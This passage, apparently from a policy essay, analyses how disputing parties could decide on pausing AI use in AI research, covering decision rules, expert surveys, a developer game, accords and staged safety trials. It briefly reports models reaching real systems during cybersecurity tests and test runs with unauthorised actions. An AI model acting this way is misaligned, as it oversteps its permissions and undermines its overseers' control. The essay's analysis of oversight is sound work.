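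The most worried party favors stopping because the table assigns stopping a loss of only 20 if AI research outruns oversight. That figure assumes that other developers stop too. If they don't, the danger remains and the loss might be 90. The party's expected loss from stopping would then rise from 25 to 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.1 × 40 = 74, slightly worse than carrying on, and it would prefer the safeguard condition, with an expected loss of 30.8.

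A much smaller change would have been enough, since the most worried party switches once the loss from stopping passes about 28. If that loss exceeds 40, stopping does worse than the safeguard condition in all three cases, so no set of probabilities could justify stopping. A supporter of stopping could fairly reply that rivals would undermine the safeguard condition too, so the condition's loss of 40 is too low. The condition's loss would have to reach about 80 before the most worried party preferred the 14-day wait.

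### Scoring with each party's own weights

A single figure for loss doesn't show what went into it. In multi-criteria scoring, the parties list the criteria that matter, score every option on each one, and then apply their own weights. An option's total is Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is its score on criterion k and wₖ is the weight a party gives that criterion. Each party's weights add up to 1.

Suppose the 14-day wait scores 2 out of 10 for protection against catastrophe and 9 for keeping useful research moving, while the safeguard condition scores 7 for protection and 5 for research. A party that gives protection a weight of w and research a weight of 1 − w scores the wait at 2w + 9(1 − w) and the condition at 7w + 5(1 − w). It prefers the condition if w is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. If the condition scored 3 for protection, the party would prefer it only if w were above 80 percent.

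Asking people in general terms how important safety is produces useless weights. Analysts should instead ask how much research speed people would give up to move from the worst protection on the list to the best. Decision analysts call the answers swing weights.

The method works well when the parties have different values, but the scores can obscure a disagreement about facts. Someone who doubts that any test can show safeguards to be adequate will not give the condition a score of 7 for protection, however much weight they put on protection. As in an argument map, the parties can also count one concern twice under different names.

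Weights have the advantage that they can be reused when the available policies change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to recover each stakeholder's weights so that officials can do this. A regulator could do the same with AI interventions, since developers and legislators keep proposing new ones.

### Minimax regret

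Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. If AI research outruns oversight, carrying on has a loss of 100 and stopping, the best option, has a loss of 20, so the regret of carrying on is 100 − 20 = 80. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | AI research outruns oversight | Progress speeds up but people can monitor it | No marked speed-up | Largest regret |
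|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 80 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| 14-day wait | 60 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Safeguard condition | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Stop | 0 | 25 | 40 | 40 |

The rule favours the safeguard condition, whose loss in the worst case is 40. It would favour stopping only if that loss were above 60.

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces minimax regret to Abraham Wald in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1951. Theorists of policy choice have used it more than any other approach since a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). Climate researchers use it too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies that are each best under one set of assumptions, calculates how each would do if another set were true, and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret. In that paper, this leads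 to faster cuts in emissions.

The least worried party can reasonably object that minimax regret gives a disaster the same influence whether its probability is 70 percent or one in a million. The parties therefore have to decide which cases are plausible enough to include, which reopens the dispute about probabilities they were trying to avoid. Minimising average regret, which the climate study also considers, doesn't help. It ranks interventions the same way expected loss would if every case were equally likely, and nobody in the dispute believes that.

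### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems like climate change, where people disagree about how the world works as well as about the numbers. Their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* describes the method. Analysts start with a proposed option instead of a forecast and look for conditions that would make it fail.

1. Agree with the parties on the options, the uncertain factors, a model that links them and the measures of success.
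2. Run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the combinations in which the proposed option does badly, and describe what they have in common.
4. Change the option to deal with those conditions, compare it with the alternatives and repeat.

Lempert and David Groves tested a water plan this way for an agency in the Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly when the climate became drier, imported supplies fell, and less rain than expected soaked into the ground. Managers could then consider additions, such as more efficient water use, without first agreeing on how likely that combination was.

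The loss table can be used for a very small version of this analysis. There are 66 ways to divide 100 percent among the three cases in steps of 10 points. The safeguard condition has the lowest expected loss in 43 of them, stopping in 13, the 14-day wait in five and carrying on in four, with one tie between waiting and carrying on. Treating 43 out of 66 as the probability that the safeguard condition is right would be a mistake, because it assumes that all 66 combinations are equally plausible. Most sceptics would give the worst case less than a 10 percent chance, and only 11 of the combinations do so.

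The condition's worst-case loss of 40 assumes that safeguard tests usually catch a dangerous model. If they usually miss one, the loss might be 85, and the middle party would then prefer even the 14-day wait. A developer could respond by changing the condition, for example to require two independent evaluators to agree that the safeguards work before it uses the model.

The main obstacle to a full study is that nobody has a model of how AI speeds up AI research that can be checked the way water engineers check theirs, against decades of rainfall and demand. Even METR's estimate of AI's recent effect on research at Anthropic is very uncertain. Thousands of model runs would mostly show the consequences of the analysts' own assumptions, though the parties may still learn which of those assumptions their choice depends on.

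### Keeping options open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible step has an extra disadvantage if waiting would bring useful information, because taking the step gives up the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

In the illustration, suppose the developer could learn which of the three cases it was in before choosing. The least worried party's expected loss would fall from 5.35 to 0.01 × 20 + 0.29 × 10 + 0.70 × 0 = 3.1. The middle party's would fall from 18.6 to 11, and the most worried party's from 25 to 16. All three would gain despite disagreeing about the danger, so all three should accept some delay to find out. A 14-day wait adds only 0.33 points to the least worried party's expected loss, so that party should accept it if research during the wait would bring about a seventh of the 2.25-point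 reduction that full knowledge would bring. Two weeks of research might achieve that much, though it won't identify the case with certainty.

A developer learns very little just by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, compares deploying a system at once, waiting, and running a pilot. A company that waits can watch the technology improve but learns nothing about its own use of it, while a company that runs a pilot learns more, at some cost. Anthropic's rule is closer to running a pilot than to just waiting, because safety researchers can use the new model from the first day.

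*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal. A series of steps contains a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, can limit its losses in the meantime and faces a meaningful decision at the end. The 14-day rule is weak on the last point because the wait ends without a decision. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but what it learns during that time is worth little unless a serious finding would keep the model out of capabilities research on day 15.

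Option value can also count against caution. A developer that stops may lose its researchers to rivals and be unable to start again. Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo, so it is of little help to parties who disagree about which step that is.

### How experts rate the options

Expert surveys are an obvious source for the losses and scores that a real decision needs. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each of 50 practices. Agreement was 98 percent for each of three practices: risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Pausing development after detecting dangerous capabilities scored 1.6 on a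 scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Two other practices are more relevant to the question of whether to wait, and they received weaker support. Treating internal deployment much like external deployment scored 1.0. Avoiding the deployment of models far more capable than any existing one scored 0.6, and 16.2 percent disagreed with it, more than for any other practice.

This near-consensus is less useful for choosing between practices than it looks. The respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey and gave no reasons. They also didn't have to trade one practice against another, which made it easy to support both audits and pauses. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement.

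*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later used more specific statements. In autumn 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts responded, though not all of them answered every question. On the same scale, they gave 0.83 to pausing when a model passes a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place, a proposal close to the safeguard condition. They gave 1.27 to pausing after a model crosses a red line, a capability judged unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

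The same experts agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and that the limits of current tests make thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). They were neutral (0.00) on using risk thresholds as a strict rule for deployment. So they supported something like the safeguard condition in principle but doubted that anyone could apply it well, which means the condition's worst-case loss of 40 may be too low. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good tool.

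RAND's experts were much more pessimistic about mandatory measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US specialists in January and February 2025 about 11 types of legal and policy measure. The specialists considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They grew more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds of questions.

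This is compatible with the 98 percent support for audits in 2023, because Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, while Romanosky and colleagues asked which measures governments and others could realistically use to influence them. A regulator who takes protection scores from one survey and feasibility scores from the other should keep them as separate criteria. The American specialists answered before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed what is politically possible.

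People who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which remedies they favour, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

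The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also considered a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. They expected less severe harm in that world but still gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities, more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. This is a reason to doubt any loss table in which moderate measures remove nearly all the danger. But the experts judged the efforts as a bundle, so we can't tell from their answers what a 14-day wait would add.

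### Where the calculations mislead

The illustration began with agreed losses, which real parties don't have. *Producing Policy Recommendations* notes that theorists usually leave the choice of loss function to the analyst, and this choice can decide the result. For example, someone might think that losing control of AI would be 100 times worse than the table assumes, because it would affect every future generation. If the worst-case losses are multiplied by 100 and the others stay the same, stopping has the lowest expected loss above a probability of about 1.5 percent, instead of 60 percent, and minimax regret also favours stopping. The least worried party, still at 1 percent, would switch from carrying on to the safeguard condition.

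Some people would reject the table altogether. Olle Häggström makes a moral case for taking every chance of delay. His claim is about what a company may do, so a larger number in one of the cells wouldn't capture it.

The list of options matters as much as the losses. If someone adds a 60-to-90-day wait with losses of 50, 10 and 5, it becomes the best option when the probability of the worst case is between about 5 and 17.5 percent, replacing the 14-day wait in part of that range and the condition in the rest. Respondents to the 2023 survey suggested another 50 practices when asked what was missing.

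A list of options can also leave out whole kinds of intervention. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI policy concentrates on models and neglects other places to intervene, such as organisational processes and professional training. It compares this to rebuilding the levees after Hurricane Katrina while overlooking the run-down public services that made the flood deadlier. The options in the loss table all concern when a developer may use a new model, and none covers who reviews the changes that AI makes to training, which might matter more.

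Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even when the new option is not chosen. Suppose a regulator has already ruled out carrying on. The condition still has the smallest worst regret, at 20, against 38 for stopping and 60 for the 14-day wait. Someone then proposes a worldwide shutdown of large computing clusters, with a loss of 0 if AI research outruns oversight and 100 otherwise. Its worst regret is 98, so it would not be chosen. But if research does outrun oversight, the smallest possible loss is now 0 instead of 20, which raises the condition's worst regret from 20 to 40. The regulator would now choose stopping, whose worst regret is still 38.

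*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that regret-based choices very often depend on which rejected options were considered. Adding an option can't change the choice among the existing ones if one of them does at least as well as the new option in every case. A regulator can protect the result from other additions by admitting only options that some party would seriously adopt. Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because a new option leaves the average losses of the others unchanged.

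Combining the parties' rankings by majority vote can fail to produce a clear winner. On the original table, the safeguard condition beats each of the other options by two parties to one. But suppose the most worried party decides that safeguard tests would only reassure people about dangerous systems. Its first choice is still stopping, but it now prefers carrying on openly to the safeguard condition. Then carrying on beats the condition, the condition beats stopping, and stopping beats carrying on, each by two to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

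Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule can fully escape this. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can always satisfy four modest conditions:

- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- It puts one option above another if everyone does.
- Its order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

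The theorem applies only to rankings, so the parties can avoid it by also comparing how strongly they feel. They would then have to agree that 10 points of loss mean the same to a worker, a developer and a government. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that averaging everyone's probabilities and losses separately can favour an option that every party thinks is worse than another on the list. A regulator who wants to use a formula should therefore get the parties to accept it before anyone has worked out which option it favours.

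## Reaching a decision the parties can accept

Parties who understand each other's reasons and have compared the options carefully may still want different things. A developer or regulator then needs a decision that enough of them will accept, even if some think it is the wrong one. There are five common ways to reach such a decision.

| Way of deciding | What it needs | When to choose it | Who has little or no say |
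|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a measure for different reasons | A specific measure that serves several aims | The parties disagree about principles or about which danger matters most | People whose aims the measure doesn't serve |
| Bargaining across issues | Parties who care about different things and can keep their promises | Interests conflict and the facts are mostly settled | Anyone with nothing to offer, such as future generations |
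| Mutual conditional commitments | A way to see whether the others keep their side | Each party would act if it knew its rivals would | The public, if only companies take part |
| Majority or expert decision | An agreed electorate, or experts whom the parties trust | A majority for priorities, experts for technical facts | Outvoted minorities and foreigners, or lay people who bear the risk |
| Decision by an accountable authority | Legal power, good information and someone who can overrule the decision-maker | Time is short, or a party gains by holding out | People without access to the authority |

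Whether a referendum or a panel of experts decides can change the outcome. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites a September poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development. A referendum might therefore stop work that a panel would allow to continue, though people who answer a poll don't have to consider the downsides of a halt.

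### Agreeing for different reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in 1995 that judges with opposed theories of law often agree on how to decide a case. Two judges may both rule that an employer can't fire someone for refusing to commit a crime, one because the dismissal is unjust and the other because it would encourage crime. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement.

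In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas apply the idea to the divide between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who worry about more distant ones. They suspect that people exaggerate the divide, but argue that the two groups could cooperate on policy even if it is real. Mandatory incident reporting is a good candidate. Timnit Gebru could use the reports to hold particular companies to account, and Amodei could use them to learn how models escape control, without either conceding that the other's concern matters more.

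Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. Suppose one party supports the 14-day wait because safety researchers need two weeks for their tests, while another supports it because it slows development. If better tools cut the testing time to two days, the first party would want to shorten the wait and the second would object. The parties should therefore settle in advance who may change the rule.

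Sunstein also described cases where people agree on a principle but still dispute how to apply it. Everyone can support "robust" safety controls if nobody has to say what counts as robust. Such agreement is easy to reach, but it postpones the argument.

### Bargains and conditional promises

Parties who care about different things can often do better by trading than by compromising on every issue. Suppose a developer and a campaign group disagree about whether a wait should last 14 or 60 days and whether the developer should publish the evidence behind its safety assessments. The developer would lose 6 points from the longer wait and 2 from publication. The campaigners would gain 3 points from the longer wait and 5 from publication.

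If the two sides meet halfway on both issues, with a 37-day wait and half the evidence published, the developer loses 4 points and the campaigners gain 4. If they keep the 14-day wait and the developer publishes everything, the developer loses only 2 and the campaigners gain 5. The developer would still want something in return, such as the campaigners' support for a law that also binds its competitors.

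Bargaining works badly for people who regard a concession as immoral, as Olle Häggström might if a developer asked him to trade away days of delay. It also ignores people who have nothing to trade, unless somebody speaks for them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and a regulator could appoint a similar representative for talks about AI.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others do. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. Similarly, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had agreed to do so. Anthropic would give up almost nothing until then, and the promise would help show whether competition is what keeps it from waiting longer than 14 days.

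Competition law makes such promises risky in the United States. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress could avoid the problem by writing the common condition into law.

### The two-developer game

A simple game shows why promises alone may not be enough. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. In the table, A's result comes first and higher numbers are better.

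| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B waits, developer A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, though they would have got 3 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't change the payoffs, so each developer still gains by breaking it.

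Now suppose the two have agreed to wait, and a developer that goes ahead anyway pays a penalty of 3 if an inspector catches it. If d is the chance of detection, the average penalty is 3d. Waiting is then the better choice when

3 > 4 − 3d, if the other developer waits, and

1 > 2 − 3d, if the other developer goes ahead.

Both conditions reduce to d > 1/3. Above that level, each developer does better by waiting, whatever it expects the other to do. In general, a penalty of F works only if d > 1/F. A penalty of 10 would need more than a 10 percent chance of detection, while a penalty of 1 would not be enough even if the inspector caught every violation.

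Large penalties can therefore partly make up for weak inspections, but only if inspectors rarely accuse honest developers. If an honest developer has a chance f of being penalized, waiting is the better choice only when d − f is above one third. An inspector who catches 60 percent of cheats but also accuses 30 percent of honest developers fails this test, while one who catches only 40 percent of cheats but accuses 1 percent of honest developers passes.

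Outsiders who could see only a company's public releases would struggle to reach even 40 percent, because the rule covers internal use. An inspector would need to see which models the company's researchers are running and for what purpose. Embedded evaluators could provide that access.

Developers build one model after another, so the threat of future retaliation can sometimes replace a formal penalty. Suppose each developer waits until it learns that the other has cheated, and then never waits again. Cheating gains a developer 1 point now but loses it 1 point on every later model if the other finds out. Let d be the chance that cheating is detected and s the chance that there will be another model after the current one. Both developers have reason to keep waiting when s is at least 1/(1 + d), which is 50 percent if detection is certain and 75 percent if d is one third. A company that expects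 its next model to decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation, so promises to wait are least reliable when Amodei's warnings would matter most.

In the original numbers, each developer would like to go ahead alone. A developer that fears the technology enough might value that outcome at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then wait without the threat of a penalty if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other would wait too. Verification also helps here because it gives an honest developer grounds for that confidence.

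### Citizens' panels and AI mediators

Only companies take part in the decisions, but the public bears much of the risk. Citizens' panels give ordinary people time to question experts and discuss an issue before making recommendations. The most useful precedents are panels whose members were asked to make a trade-off.

In 2019, two juries of 18 people met for five days each in Coventry and Manchester to discuss whether organisations should use AI systems that are more accurate but can't explain their answers. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors generally put accuracy first in health care but gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A panel on the waiting period could similarly consider how much delay to useful research people would accept for better testing.

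Other panels have taken on broader questions. In November 2023, eleven members of the British public followed events around the government's AI safety summit and made recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends in 2024 to discuss European AI policy. These groups are too small to measure public opinion precisely, but they are valuable for the reasons and conditions they produce. Some participatory projects don't include the public. For example, researchers tested the toolkit in *The wicked problem of AI policy design* with 23 people who already worked in technology.

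A panel can also damage trust if officials promise too much. President Macron told France's climate convention of 150 citizens that he would pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government later changed or dropped many of them. The convention's members rated the official response 3.3 out of 10. A regulator should say at the start whether a panel will decide or advise, and respond to each recommendation it rejects.

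Language models may make deliberation cheaper. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a public question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

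*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were members of the public, not trained facilitators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards and preferred the revised statements, even after accounting for the extra effort they had put in. But the revisions tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers justified. A regulator might welcome that when a minority bears most of the risk, but should not present the result as a measure of majority opinion.

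The model in those experiments is now very old, and a current one could probably write better statements, but that would not solve the other problems. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for them. That would be an awkward way to settle a dispute about how much control to give AI. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans.

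Critics also question the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to do this may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. In practice, a mediator looking for words that both Mark Zuckerberg and Aaron Scher could approve might end up with a statement that commits neither of them to anything. A regulator could instead ask for a short list of statements that represents the main positions. It could also let an independent body choose the model, since AI developers have a stake in the outcome.

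### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act called for a code of practice to spell out what providers of general-purpose models must do. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts circulated three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

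Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other providers have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Musk's company, then called xAI, accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code does not require a waiting period.

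Participation was unequal. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society organisations had far less access. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information. The independent experts still controlled the text, so no company could veto it.

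### The White House Accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in September. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Jensen Huang helped win their support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text.

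President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026, days after the dinner. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch but didn't sign. The drafters held no public consultation.

Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the work. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce them in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

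Huang had questioned Amodei's warnings about AI at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*), yet both men signed. They may have agreed on audits while still disagreeing about the danger, as Sunstein would expect. They may also have agreed because the text they signed doesn't specify what an audit has to cover.

The companies have since made slightly more specific commitments, according to a Reuters report on their 3 December meeting with officials, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to meet by that date.

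Verification depends most on the auditor. The Accord's signatories promised only an external auditor or evaluator, who could work from outside the companies, although Townhall praises the Accord for embedding evaluators inside them. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules for auditors, partly so that careful firms don't lose business to careless ones. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

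In the game, the Accord's penalty is zero, so even certain detection wouldn't make a reluctant company comply. Courts might eventually impose a penalty. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that ignored them could then find it harder to defend against a negligence suit.

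### Does seeking consensus produce weak rules?

If everyone has to agree, the least willing party sets the limit. Suppose three developers would accept waits of at most 0, 14 and 90 days. Requiring unanimity would produce no wait, a majority vote could produce 14 days, and an authority could impose 90. The Accord fits this pattern, since its main drafter opposes a coordinated slowdown and it contains no waiting period. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams.

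The record of voluntary promises also supports the objection. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which then had no sanctions, reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on what they had disclosed about keeping the voluntary commitments they made to President Biden in 2023. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for securing model weights. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a promise is of limited use to outsiders if they can't check whether it was kept.

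Defenders of consensus can reply that a weak rule now may be better than a strong one years later. Townhall argues that the Accord beats years of rulemaking. The Accord could also lead to something stronger. Its text allows for turning the commitments into law, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. The companies added deadlines within ten weeks.

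Industry cooperation has also worked elsewhere. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with real improvements, but found that peer pressure depended partly on the presence of a federal regulator. AI developers have no comparable regulator in the United States.

The objection is therefore right about agreements in which every company has a veto and nobody is penalized for breaking a promise. It is much weaker against the EU code, because the companies could influence the text but not control it, and the Act would still apply to them if they refused to sign. An authority can also be captured, since it relies on developers for much of its information. Before endorsing an agreement, a regulator should ask what each signatory would have to do that it wasn't already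 planning to do, and what would happen if it didn't.

### What to offer those who lose

People may accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and found that their view of the police and courts depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won. The survey covered personal dealings with officials, so it is only suggestive for a dispute about AI.

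A developer that adopts the 14-day wait can still offer something to each group that wanted another option. It could guarantee researchers who wanted the model at once that it will not extend the wait without a written reason. It could show the test results to people who wanted 60 days and let them argue formally for an extension before the wait ends. It could also respond publicly to proposals from critics who put present harms first, and explain any rejections.

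Scher would probably still reject the result, because he thinks the work should stop. The developer should say openly that it has overruled him and should not count his participation as consent.

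## Trying an intervention in stages

People who argued against a rule and lost may still accept it if the developer promises to test it and drop it if it doesn't work. In a staged trial, a developer or regulator decides beforehand what to measure and when to stop, then introduces the intervention in limited steps.

### Designing the trial

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "The wait makes AI safer" is too vague to fail. "Safety researchers find serious faults during the wait that earlier tests missed" is not.
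2. Choose a comparison, because otherwise nobody can tell what would have happened anyway.
3. Define the measure. If it is the number of serious faults, ask someone who doesn't know when each fault came to light to judge how serious it is.
4. Set the size and length of each stage so that the trial could detect the smallest effect that would matter.
5. Write down which results would widen the trial and which would stop it immediately.
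6. Decide who will see the results, and commit to releasing bad ones as well as good ones.

The comparison is the hardest part of testing a waiting period. A developer finishes only a few frontier models a year, and they differ in many ways, so comparing models that waited with models that didn't would take far too long. It is more practical to compare research projects. Suppose 40 capability projects want to use a new model. After the 14-day wait, the company could give it to 20 of them at random and make the other 20 wait another two weeks. The difference in their progress would show how much the model speeds up research, and no project would get the model sooner than the rule allows. However, with 40 projects the company could reliably detect only a large difference, and code sharing between teams would make the difference harder to detect.

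METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025, randomly choosing which of 246 tasks 16 experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is no longer a good measure of how useful AI is, but it is a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions.

### How long to wait

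Suppose researchers find half of a model's remaining serious faults in any 30-day period. The share found after t days is then 1 − 2^(−t/30).

| Days of testing | Share of serious faults found |
|---|---|
| 14 | 28% |
| 28 | 48% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 90 | 88% |
| 100 | 90% |

On these assumptions, a 14-day wait would miss nearly three quarters of the serious faults, and finding 90 percent would take about 100 days. But these results depend heavily on the 30-day figure, which nobody has measured. If half the faults came to light within a week, a 14-day wait would reveal 75 percent of them. If it took 90 days to find half, the same wait would reveal only 10 percent. The rate probably isn't constant either, because researchers tend to find the easy faults first. They may find more faults in the early days than the table shows, and the last few may take much longer.

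The developer can estimate the rate by recording the day it finds each serious fault. It has to keep looking after the wait ends on day 14, or it won't know how many faults it missed during the wait.

Fourteen days is longer than outside testers often get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, shows that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had eight days to examine Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, AISI had three working days. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU code of practice, however, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's wait.

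### How many runs to make

A model that behaves well in every test may still occasionally cause a serious incident. If the true rate of incidents is r per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on r of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer needs about 3,000 clean runs before it can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 percent. If one incident occurs, it needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

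Even 3,000 clean runs may not be enough. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes Anthropic's review of over 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, which found three cases where models had reached real systems. If each case was a single run, that is about one in 47,000, and a sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 6 percent chance of including one. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use, because repeating the same task 3,000 times mostly tests that task.

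It also takes many runs to show that a safeguard works. In an AISI test in July 2026, 10 of 122 runs contained actions that nobody had authorised, a rate of 8.2 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new safeguard halves the rate, from p₁ = 0.082 to p₂ = 0.041. The number of runs it needs with the safeguard, and again without it, is

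n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real halving. The result is about 540 runs in each group. With only 122 in each, the developer would detect the improvement about one time in four, and might discard a good safeguard because the trial was too small.

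The developer also needs to decide beforehand when to analyse the results. If it checks after every 50 runs and stops as soon as the safeguard seems to work, the chance of a false success rises well above 5 percent.

### Four ways to proceed in stages

| Method | What changes from stage to stage | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged model release | Who can use the model, or what they can do with it | Faults that appear only in use | The developer's own staff may already be using the model freely |
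| Regulatory sandbox | How much a firm can do under a regulator's supervision | How a rule works in practice | Firms volunteer, so the most reluctant ones stay away |
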